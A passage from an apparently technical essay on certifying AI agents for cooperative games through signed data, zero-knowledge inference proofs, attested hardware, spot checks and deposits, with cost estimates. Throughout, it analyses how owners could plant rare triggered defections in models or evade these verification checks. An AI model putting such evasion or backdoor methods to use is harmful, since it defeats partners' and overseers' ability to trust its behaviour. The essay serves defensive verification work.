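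The usual reply is that somebody else can vouch for the data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* points out that work on proofs of training generally assumes the data is authentic, which trusted sources or outside authentication could ensure. For example, a newspaper could sign the hash of each article in its archive, and a hospital could sign its records. The relation would then also require every document in the dataset to have a valid signature from an approved source. This is the same remedy as the tax office's signed commitment to a citizen's income, and it prevents the owner from inventing documents.

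Signatures don't prevent the owner from selecting which documents to train on. An owner who may use any part of a signed archive could pick only the articles in which a betrayal pays off. To rule this out, the source can sign the archive as a whole, and the relation can require the owner to use all of it in an order set by the auditor's random number. Signatures on web pages give less assurance, because an owner can publish bad documents under another name and wait for an archive to collect and sign them. Much of the data that shapes a model's conduct also comes from its owner, who writes the example conversations or generates them with another model, so no independent source exists to sign them.

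Baker and colleagues suggest methods that don't depend on signatures, such as protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff. People who assemble a dataset usually know what is in it. But these methods work best when a violation needs many accomplices, and one person could write 250 documents in a week.

Signed data is most promising for a short final stage of training. Suppose a marketplace writes and signs 1,000 example negotiations, and each member has to prove that it fine-tuned its model on exactly those. At VeriLoRA's speed, the proof for a model like OPT-13B would take about nine days on one graphics card. The member would no longer choose the data for that stage, but it would still choose the starting weights, and a rule it had trained in earlier could survive if none of the 1,000 negotiations contains the rule's trigger.

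## Tying the certificate to the model that acts

A certificate proves a property of the committed weights, but it doesn't guarantee that the owner uses them. A company can commit to a reciprocator, get a certificate that it outputs C when the bit is 1, and then let a different program make the move. The certificate is still accurate, but the opponent's program receives a 1, cooperates and gets 0, while the company gets 5.

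If both owners can switch programs like this without changing what the other sees, both have undetectable deviations, and Duclaux and colleagues' theorem implies that mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome. Such switching undermines every kind of certificate, including a proof that covers all 10^5000 messages.

Owners also have everyday reasons to switch models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a provider that serves a cheaper model at busy times, and one that replaces a model with a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. An audit of the original model would miss both switches. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a bank audit in which the auditor receives a zero-knowledge proof that the declared model produced an output, but still has to check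 separately that the bank has deployed that model.

### A proof with every move

Luck and colleagues illustrate the standard remedy with an insurance company that has passed an audit. The company publishes a commitment to the audited model. For each claim, it sends the customer a decision and an inference proof that the committed model reached that decision from the claim. A company that has switched models can't produce the proof.

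In the one-bit game, the proof's public data are the commitment, the bit and the move. The certified model outputs C when the bit is 1, so its owner can't produce a valid proof for D in that case. If the players agree that a move without a valid proof counts as D, and that nobody's cooperation takes effect until both proofs pass, a player who switches models to defect gets 1 instead of 5.

The moves must be held back, because finding that a proof is missing doesn't help a player whose payment has already gone through. But an arbiter who can hold both moves and recognise a D could cancel any C played against that D, and the players wouldn't need certificates. Certificates matter when nobody can tell from a move whether it is a defection.

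Two companies' models might negotiate a long contract in which one clause causes harm a year later. The inference proof shows which model wrote the clause. The certificate puts an upper bound on how often that model writes such clauses, about 3 in 10,000 if it passed 10,000 test negotiations without one. Neither is much use without the other. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) objects that an inference proof shows only that the computation was correct, so a model's confident falsehood would pass. A harmful clause would pass too, and only the certificate gives evidence that such clauses are rare.

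### The identity test that remains

The partner still tests identity by checking that the commitment in each inference proof matches the one in the certificate. This test is as strict as the clique program's, since changing one weight changes the commitment. But it compares a player's model with the one certified earlier, not with the partner's model. Two players with completely different models can therefore both pass, and neither has to learn which model the other uses.

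How well the model stays hidden depends on how the owner makes the commitment. In NanoZK, Wang identifies a model by a Merkle root calculated from its weights, and every layer's proof refers to that root. Because the root is a plain hash, anyone with a copy of the weights can calculate it and recognize the model. If a company secretly uses an unmodified open model, a partner could find out by calculating the root of every public model. The commitments that Luck and colleagues describe prevent this by including a random number.

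| | Plain hash or Merkle root | Commitment with a random number |
|---|---|---|
| Can the owner switch models unnoticed? | No | No |
| Can someone who has the weights recognise the model? | Yes | No |
| Can two partners tell that they met the same model? | Yes | Only if the owner reuses the commitment |
| Can a cheated partner warn others about the model? | Yes, until the owner changes a weight | Yes, until the owner makes a new commitment |

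If the owner updates the model every month, each certificate covers only that month's weights, however small the change. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) compared the raw scores that models gave to possible next tokens. Repeated runs of the same model differed by at most 10.9 in total, but one training step on a single example changed the scores by at least 471. A partner could easily tell the two versions apart, but still wouldn't know whether the new one defects more often, so the owner needs a new certificate.

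The owner can keep the old certificate after a change that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. If the owner replaces only the random number used in the commitment, they can prove in zero knowledge that the old and new commitments hide the same weights. If they swap two neurons, they could prove that the new weights are the old ones in a different order.

An owner may give each partner a fresh commitment so that partners can't compare commitments to tell whether they are dealing with the same model. The owner then has to show that the certificate still applies. It can do this by proving that the new commitment hides the same weights as one of the commitments on an auditor's published list. If the list covers 50 models, each partner learns only that it is dealing with one of the 50.

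An owner with several certified models can cheat by choosing between them. Suppose it has 100, and each defects in a different 3 of every 10,000 negotiations. The owner could run all 100 on the partner's messages and send the reply of any model that defects. It would find a defecting model in about 3% of negotiations, a hundred times the certified rate, and every reply would come with a valid proof. The partner can prevent this by requiring the owner to commit to one model before the negotiation starts.

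### What lies outside the weights

The weights only turn text into scores for the next token. Other parts of the system also affect the move, and an owner who controls any of them can defect while using certified weights.

| Part | How an owner could use it to defect | What the partner needs |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | Include a phrase that triggers a rare defection | A commitment to the prompt, made before the audit |
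| Tools | Return a false result | Proof of where each result came from |
| Sampling randomness | Run the model again until it outputs D | A random number supplied by the partner |
| Memory | Add a note that the partner cheated last time | A hash of the memory after every turn |
| Program that turns text into a move | Read "C" and play D | The program's code included in the proof |

Tools are a particular problem for reciprocators, which defect by design when the bit is 0. Suppose the model calls a tool to check whether its opponent holds a certificate. The owner can make the tool return a 0, and the certified model will output D. The inference proof is still valid, because the certified model did output D on a 0. In the bare one-bit game, the opponent would see the 0 in the proof's public data and object, but if the tool call is part of a private transcript, the opponent sees only the D.

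Pal and colleagues note that a provider can always claim to have drawn any token that had some chance of appearing. They suggest proving the sampling step separately, which takes little computation, but they consider cheating unlikely because it saves almost none. That may be true of a company that sells answers, but a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 2 by claiming to have drawn a D. The proof should therefore use a random number from the partner, as Solberg's system does.

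The program that turns the model's text into a move can change the outcome even if nobody lies. If the model writes "C, if you deliver by Friday", one program might read the first letter and play C, while another might treat any condition as a refusal and play D. The auditor should test the model with the same program that will interpret its output in play.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes a public document for each agent that lists its components and the kind of proof its partners should expect for each. It concludes that no single kind of proof is yet enough for agents that call a model on another company's servers. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) addresses such agents with a proof for every turn, covering the user's message, the model's reply, any tool calls and a hash of the agent's updated state. Each turn starts from the previous hash, so nobody can insert a false memory between turns.

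The system authenticates the model's reply with zkTLS, a method for proving that a particular server sent particular data over an encrypted connection. This shows which company sent the reply but not which weights produced it, so the company that runs the model could still switch it for another.

### Proving a whole agent run

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou et al., 2026) covers the model and its tools in a single proof. It treats an agent's run as one long transcript containing the instructions, the user's messages, everything the model wrote and every tool result.

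As in DeepProve, a single run of the model over the finished transcript is enough to check every token the model wrote.

The model didn't write the tool results, so they need separate proofs. If a result came from a website, the owner adds a zkTLS proof that the site sent it. If it came from a program, the owner adds a proof from a zkVM, a system that can prove what an ordinary program outputs. The main proof then checks that the text in the transcript matches the results proven this way.

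In the example, suppose the model looks up its opponent in a public registry of certificates. A zkTLS proof shows that the registry returned a 1, and the main proof shows that the certified model read the 1 and wrote C. An owner who replaces the 1 with a 0 cannot prove that the registry returned the 0. But an owner who can choose the registry could set up one that returns a 0, with a valid zkTLS proof. The partners therefore have to agree in advance on the tools as well as the property.

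zkAgent took about 0.4 seconds per token to produce a proof for a 512-token transcript from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, or around three and a half minutes for the whole transcript. This was 767 times faster than zkGPT, an earlier system, and the time to check the proof fell from 73 minutes to 0.42 seconds. For a real run of a coding assistant, the proof took 99.74 seconds to produce and 0.28 seconds to check.

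zkAgent also chooses its rounding so that an honest owner can always complete a proof, whatever the input. This removes the innocent reason for a refusal that exists in Solberg's system, so partners can treat a missing proof as a defection.

### Attested machines

Evidence other than a zero-knowledge proof can tie a certificate to a model's action. The IETF's *SPICE-INFERENCE-CHAIN* (2026), a draft format for recording how an AI agent produced its output, accepts either a zero-knowledge proof or a statement signed by an attested processor.

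*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a machine that signs a hash of the weights it has loaded together with a number used only once, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as new. After each computation, the machine also signs hashes of the inputs and outputs, which the partner can compare with its own question and the reply.

An auditor can run the certification inside such a machine too. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, do this as follows:

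1. The owner sends the encrypted model to the machine, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
2. The machine runs the test and signs a statement that links the model's hash, the test's hash and the score. Anyone can look up the statement in a public log.
3. When a customer later uses the model, another attested machine loads it and stops if its hash doesn't match the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, the score, the question and the reply.

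This keeps the test questions hidden from the owner, so the auditor can reuse them, whereas a zero-knowledge proof of a test score normally requires the owner to see them. The machine can also hash the system prompt and the program that reads the model's reply, without the owner having to turn either into equations. In the one-bit game, a single signed statement could therefore cover everything from the incoming bit to the final move.

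Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, rounded to 4 bits, in an attested machine without a graphics processor. It wrote 1.84 tokens per second and scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 202 tokens per second and 58.9% for a less heavily rounded version on an ordinary graphics processor.

Newer hardware reduces the overhead. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses an attested Intel processor with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, and reports under 11% for common operations. It can attest to training, fine-tuning, rounding, evaluation and whole chat sessions. It extends *Laminator* (2024), which attested to smaller models inside a single processor.

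Because the partner has to trust the chip's maker, Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating each step on machines from several makers, so that each partner can rely on the one it trusts. But the weights then sit in several machines, and a flaw in any one could expose them. Attested hardware is also vulnerable to known attacks, including physical tampering and side channels that can leak keys, and Chantasantitam and colleagues' system is not meant to stop either.

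### Checking a random path

Anchuri and colleagues replace the full proof with a spot check. The owner commits to the weights in advance, then for each question runs the model, commits to every activation in a Merkle tree, and sends the answer. The verifier picks one of the output neurons at random and asks for its value, its weights and the values of the neurons that feed into it. If the neuron's value is inconsistent with the other numbers, the verifier rejects the answer. Otherwise it picks one of those feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input.

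If an owner switches models, the new model's activations won't fit the committed weights. The verifier follows a whole path because Anchuri and colleagues found that two models differ mostly in their later layers, so a single check in the middle would often pass. They tested this on Llama-2-7B and its chat version, whose weights are very similar. On 25 pieces of text, the differences between the two were always above 0.01 and were largest in the final layers.

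| For Llama-2-7B | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove | about 6 milliseconds | 388 seconds |
| Time to check | 12 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Size of proof | about 3.4 MB | 183 KB |

The method gains speed by giving up secrecy. Each check shows the verifier real weights, so a verifier who runs enough checks could gradually collect the hidden model. The commitment to the weights also contains no random number, so anyone who has the model can recognise its commitment. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the path in zero knowledge, which should still take much less computation than proving the whole calculation, but they haven't built this. The verifier also has to choose the path after the owner commits, so both sides must be online. Producing a proof that a third party could check later is still an open problem.

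The check is also much weaker against an owner who falsifies a run than against one who uses another model. An owner who wants a D could run the certified model, change one activation so that the output becomes D, and calculate everything after it correctly. A layer of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations, so a random path finds the false one with a probability of at most 1 in 4,096. The verifier would need about 12,300 paths to catch the owner 95% of the time. In tests of a different forgery, the attacker tried to reconstruct a full set of activations and failed on every one of about 3.5 million paths. Anchuri and colleagues say that stronger attacks may exist, and that they haven't shown their method is secure against arbitrary cheating by the owner of a language model.

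### Making a switch expensive

A small chance of detection may be enough if the penalty is large. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) gives the usual condition. A provider puts down a deposit S. A verifier repeats each calculation with probability c, and a provider caught cheating loses a fraction α of its deposit. If cheating gains Δ, honesty pays whenever

cαS ≥ Δ.

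In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an owner gains 2 by switching to a defector. If the verifier repeats 1% of moves and a cheat loses the whole deposit, a deposit of 200 is enough. If the only check is a single random path, the chance c of catching an owner who falsifies one activation is at most 1/4,096, so the deposit has to be at least 8,192. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator were a million instead of 5, the deposit would have to be about 100 million even at a 1% checking rate.

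The condition can also fail after a penalty. Suppose a cheat loses only half its deposit, so the owner has to put down 400. After one penalty, 200 is left and the expected loss from cheating again is 1, less than the gain of 2. The owner should have to top up the deposit before playing again.

Repeating a calculation normally requires the weights, which the owner wants to hide. In *EigenAI* (2026), a randomly chosen committee repeats a disputed calculation inside attested machines, and the provider loses its deposit if members holding at least two thirds of the committee's deposits get a different answer. Using attested machines brings back the need to trust the hardware. The answers must also match exactly, which ordinary floating-point calculation doesn't guarantee. *TAO* (2025) tolerates small rounding differences. The provider and any challenger both put down deposits, which discourages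 false accusations, and users' fees pay for random audits.

Deposits deter only owners who value the money more than what they would gain by defecting. They also don't necessarily compensate the victim. EigenAI splits a forfeited deposit between the challengers and the verifiers, so a partner who loses money to a switched model gets a share only by bringing the challenge.

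## What proofs cost and when the stakes justify them

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, certificates can raise each player's payoff from 1 to 3, so a player who spends more than 2 per game on proofs would do better without them. This limit once ruled out proofs about large models unless the stakes were enormous, but provers have become far faster since 2024.

### How fast provers are

In 2025, zkGPT took just under 25 seconds to prove inference for GPT-2. Gailly and colleagues describe it as a partial proof of concept covering a single token. Another system from that year, running on one processor core, needed 150 seconds per token for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. At that speed, proving a thousand-token answer would take more than 41 hours, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of published benchmarks.

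The table lists three provers from 2026 alongside zkLLM and the random-path check, which Anchuri and colleagues both timed on the same model. One of the 2026 provers comes from Attestable, an Israeli startup. According to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*, the company wants AI laboratories and governments to use its technology to show one another how they run their systems.

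| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s per run | 183 KB | 2.4 s |
| Random path (reveals weights) | Llama-2-7B | 6 ms per run | 3.4 MB | 12 ms |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 tokens per minute | — | 1–3.7 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens per minute | — | 1–3.7 s |
| Attestable, August | Gemma 4 31B | 53 tokens per second | 4.35–7.92 MiB | 0.16–0.65 s |
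| FlashProve, November | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 110 tokens per second | 18.78 MB | 17 s |

Attestable and Anthropic each used a single Nvidia H100 GPU. DeepProve can also split its work across several machines, which raises its speed to 1,855 tokens per minute.

Maverick is by far the largest model here, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its weights into groups and uses only some of them for each token, about 17 billion weights at a time. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that FlashProve's work grows with these active weights, not the full 400 billion. FlashProve proves replies in batches after the model has written them and feeds the weights to the graphics processor from the computer's main memory, so one processor is enough.

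Gemma 4 31B uses all of its weights for every token. Multiplying FlashProve's speed in tokens per second by the number of active weights gives about 1,900 billion weights per second. Attestable reaches about 1,600 billion on one text of 16,000 tokens and 2,400 billion on four texts of 4,000 tokens each, so the two provers are about equally fast. If FlashProve's rate held for a model with 200 billion active weights, one H100 would prove about nine tokens per second.

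Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about a minute for a single request of that length.

Proofs still take much more computation than running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, compares FlashProve with vLLM, a program for serving language models, running Maverick on eight H100s. A proof took about 72 times as much processor time as generating the reply, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Anchuri and colleagues put the usual figure for cryptographic proofs at 1,000 times or more. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes the gap as narrowing over the past two years, and real-time proofs for the most capable models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

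Both fast provers accept only short texts. FlashProve accepts up to 1,024 tokens per request and Attestable up to 16,000, while Gemma 4 31B can read 256,000. Both also work on rounded models. In August, noze pointed out that Attestable hadn't named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat its tests, so a partner couldn't work out how likely a false proof was to pass.

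### The price of three certificates

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate of the cost of proving one training step works out to about $2 per hour per graphics processor. At that rate, FlashProve's proofs cost about $5 per million tokens and Attestable's about $10.50. Running Maverick without a proof would cost 5 to 7 cents per million tokens.

The simplest certificate is the one for the one-bit game. With FlashProve, the owner first commits to the weights, which takes 39 minutes, costs $1.30, and covers about 16 million requests. FlashProve handles a single request at 17.41 tokens per second, so a full-length request takes about 59 seconds and costs 3 cents. Batching 24 requests lowers the cost to half a cent each, but every partner in the batch has to wait about 221 seconds.

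In the bare one-bit game, the same proof covers every later move against a certified opponent, because the input is always 1. Real partners send different messages, and each new message needs a new proof.

If a short rule handles certified opponents and the large model runs only for the others, the proof has to cover only the rule. South and colleagues' tool needed a tenth of a second for a simple regression, and proving the rule should take no longer.

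A certificate based on test data takes much more work. Ten thousand prompts of 500 tokens come to 5 million tokens.

| Prover | Time to prove 5 million tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 | 40 days |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | 20 days |
| DeepProve on several machines | 45 hours |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | 26 hours |
| FlashProve, Maverick | 13–26 hours |

FlashProve's proofs would cost $25 if a 500-token request takes half as long to prove as a full one, and $51 if it takes just as long. Attestable's would cost about $52.

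If every FlashProve proof is 18.78 MB, the auditor must also handle 188 GB of proofs. Checking them one at a time, with 24 processor threads working on each, would take 47 hours. But 24 threads take 17 seconds to check a proof and a single thread takes only 21, so an auditor with enough memory to give each thread its own proof could finish in about two and a half hours.

An agent that takes 32 actions and adds 500 tokens to its transcript each time produces 16,000 tokens, which just fits Attestable's limit. One proof at the end of the session takes about five minutes and costs 17 cents. If the partner wants a proof before each action takes effect, the owner has to prove a transcript of 500 tokens, then one of 1,000, and so on up to 16,000. These transcripts total 264,000 tokens, and proving them takes 83 minutes and costs $2.77.

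Few of those actions are likely to matter on their own. If only the 10th, 20th and 32nd commit any money, proving the transcript at those three points takes 31,000 tokens, just under ten minutes of computing and 32 cents. Each proof covers everything that came before it, so the partner still gets evidence about all 32 actions.

Neither prover can handle longer sessions. An owner could let the agent read only its latest 16,000 tokens, but the agent would then lose access to what it had agreed to earlier, and the auditor would have to test the agent with that limit in place.

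### The break-even point

Let F be the one-time cost of a certificate, c the cost of proofs in each game, and N the number of games. Without certificates, both players defect and each gets N in total. With them, each gets 3N − F − cN. Certificates therefore pay when

F/N + c < 2.

If F is 100 and c is 1, the player needs more than 100 games. If c is 2 or more, no number of games is enough.

These payoffs are in points with no fixed dollar value, so the table shows how much cooperation has to be worth per game, in dollars, to cover the costs. The first two rows use FlashProve's prices for single requests during play and the slower of its two times for the test. The other rows use Attestable's prices and exclude the cost of committing to the weights.

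| What the owner proves | F | c | 1 game | 100 games | 10,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short output | $1.33 | $0.03 | $1.37 | $0.05 | $0.03 |
| 10,000 test prompts | $52 | $0.03 | $52 | $0.56 | $0.04 |
| 10,000 test sessions, then one proof per session | $1,677 | $0.17 | $1,677 | $17 | $0.34 |
| 10,000 test sessions, then one proof per action | $1,677 | $2.77 | $1,680 | $20 | $2.94 |

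The last two rows need full-length test sessions because 500-token prompts are poor evidence of what an agent does 15,000 tokens into a negotiation. These tests total 160 million tokens, or 35 days on one H100.

When the tests are as long as the games, each test costs as much to prove as a game, so F is about nc for n tests, and the cost per game is about c(1 + n/N). An owner who plays fewer games than the auditor ran tests is mostly paying for the tests. Three million clean sessions, enough to rule out a defection rate of one in a million, would cost about $500,000 to prove. Spread over a million games, that adds 50 cents to each, which is cheap for contracts worth thousands of dollars but far too expensive for selling cinema tickets.

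N counts only the games the certificate covers, so an owner who updates the model every month usually has to pay F every month.

A certificate helps only in games against certified opponents, because reciprocators defect against everyone else. If a share m of opponents hold certificates, the condition becomes F/(mN) + c < 2. For an owner who pays $52 for a certificate and plays 1,000 games, the certificate costs about 5 cents per game if every opponent is certified. If only 1% are, the owner cooperates in about ten games, and the certificate costs $5.20 for each. The first owners to buy certificates therefore get the least for their money, so a marketplace that wants its members to use certificates may have to subsidise early buyers.

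The two players' costs can also differ. Suppose one player's model is hard to prove things about, so its proofs cost 3 per game, while the other's cost 0.2. The first player would refuse to take part, since it would end up with 0 instead of the 1 it gets when both defect. But cooperation raises the joint payoff by 4, which is more than the 3.2 the proofs cost in total. If the second player pays the first between 1 and 1.8 per game, both do better than by defecting.

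### When a cheaper check is enough

An identity test takes very little computation. Maverick's weights take up about 200 GB at 4 bits each, so a computer that hashes a gigabyte per second would need a little over three minutes to hash them. This only has to be done once, and comparing two hashes takes far less than a millisecond.

Hardware attestation is also cheap. Phala's *Google* (2026), a price list for Gemma 4 31B on attested machines, gives $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.46 per million output tokens. Even at the higher rate, all 5 million tokens of the test would cost $2.30, including running the model. Attestable's proofs for the same number of tokens would cost about $52, not including running the model.

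Attestation is cheaper than a proof, but it stops being reliable when breaking it becomes profitable. Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the H100's attestation protects against, as noze notes, and the owner of a hidden model often has the machine in its own building. Suppose that breaking the attestation costs an owner $20,000 and that each exploited partner brings in $2 more than an honest game would. The owner then recovers the cost of the attack after 10,000 partners. An owner who expects to play 100 games has no reason to try it, so its partners can rely on attestation and save the price of a proof. If the owner could gain $50,000 by cheating on a single deal, one game would justify the attack, and 3 cents or even $52 for a proof would be a trivial expense.

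A player who needs an answer within a second may have to go without a proof. FlashProve takes about 59 seconds to prove a single request and 17 to check the proof, and neither player can move until the proofs pass. That delay is acceptable for a supply contract but not for a trade on a stock exchange.

### Proving only some of the games

Players can reduce computation and waiting by proving only a random share of games and penalising anyone who fails to produce a valid proof. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also uses random sampling, to check how countries use their AI chips. Its preferred method is to rerun the sampled work in isolated rooms, with zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative fallback if they mature.

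For two players with certified models, the procedure could work like this:

1. Each player leaves a deposit D with an arbiter and commits to a secret number from 0 to 99.
2. Each model chooses its move. Its owner commits to the input, the answer and any random numbers the model used.
3. The players reveal their secret numbers and add them. If the last two digits of the total are below 100q, the game gets a check.
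4. In a checked game, each owner has a fixed time to prove that the certified model chose its move. An owner who sends no valid proof loses the deposit.

Neither player can influence the draw, because the last two digits are random as long as one of the two numbers is random. A player who sees that a check is coming might refuse to reveal its number, so the arbiter has to treat a refusal as a failed check.

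Suppose one owner switches to a defector. With probability 1 − q there is no check and the owner gets 5. With probability q there is a check, and the arbiter resets the result to mutual cooperation and keeps the deposit, which leaves the owner with 3 − D. Switching fails to pay when

5(1 − q) + q(3 − D) ≤ 3,

which simplifies to q ≥ 2/(2 + D). With a deposit of 18, checking 10% of games is enough.

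The arbiter could treat a switcher more leniently or more harshly, but this makes little difference once the deposit is large.

| What happens to a switcher who fails a check | Final payoff | Lowest q | With D = 18 | With no deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the 5 but loses the deposit | 5 − D | 2/D | 11.1% | Nothing deters |
| Arbiter resets the result to 3 each | 3 − D | 2/(2 + D) | 10% | 100% |
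| Arbiter cancels the partner's cooperation | 1 − D | 2/(4 + D) | 9.1% | 50% |

Checking 10% of games cuts the average cost of proofs from c to 0.1c. For the agent that proves every action, this lowers the cost from $2.77 to 28 cents per session. Using FlashProve for one reply in a hundred adds 72 to 94% to an owner's cost of running the model, whereas using it for every reply multiplies that cost by 70 or more.

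A larger deposit allows fewer checks but ties up more money. Suppose that proving a game costs 1, that each deposit stays locked for a day, and that money costs 5% a year, or 0.0137% a day. The cost per game is then

2/(2 + D) + 0.000137D,

which is lowest when D is about 119 and q is about 1.7%. The players pay about 0.033 per game, a thirtieth of the cost of proving everything.

Test certificates can use the same idea. The owner runs all 10,000 prompts and commits to the answers, and the auditor then picks 1,000 for the owner to prove. If the owner had falsified 0.7% of the answers, the chance that the checks would catch none of them is below one in a thousand. The auditor must widen the margin of error by 0.7 percentage points, but the owner pays for only a tenth of the proofs, about $5 instead of $51.

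This works only if the deposit is large enough and someone can seize it. The deposit has to grow with the reward for cheating, so a small company that couldn't afford a large deposit would have to prove nearly every game if the reward were a million.

Each game in progress also needs its own deposit. Suppose an owner plays 1,000 games in the same hour on a single deposit of 18 and switches models in all of them. The arbiter checks about 100, resets them and keeps the 18. The owner still gains 2 in each of the other 900, a profit of almost 1,800.

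Random checks also work only if an honest owner can produce the proof later, when a check is drawn. The owner must keep the weights, the full input and the random numbers for as long as a check is possible, so a company that replaces its model every month can't delete the old one straight away. It must also be able to reproduce the calculation exactly, which is hard with floating-point numbers. With a deposit of 18 and a 10% checking rate, an honest owner would lose 0.018 per game on average if 1% of honest proofs failed for this reason, which is bearable. An owner whose prover failed half the time would lose 0.9 per game, almost half of what cooperation is worth.

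The arbiter can only reset a result that is still reversible. If the partner has already shipped its goods or handed over a secret, it gets 0 in that game even if a check catches the switcher, unless the arbiter compensates it from the deposit. Nine times in ten there is no check, so the partner can't claim the deposit. A partner that can't accept one such loss has to see the proof before acting and pay the full c for it.
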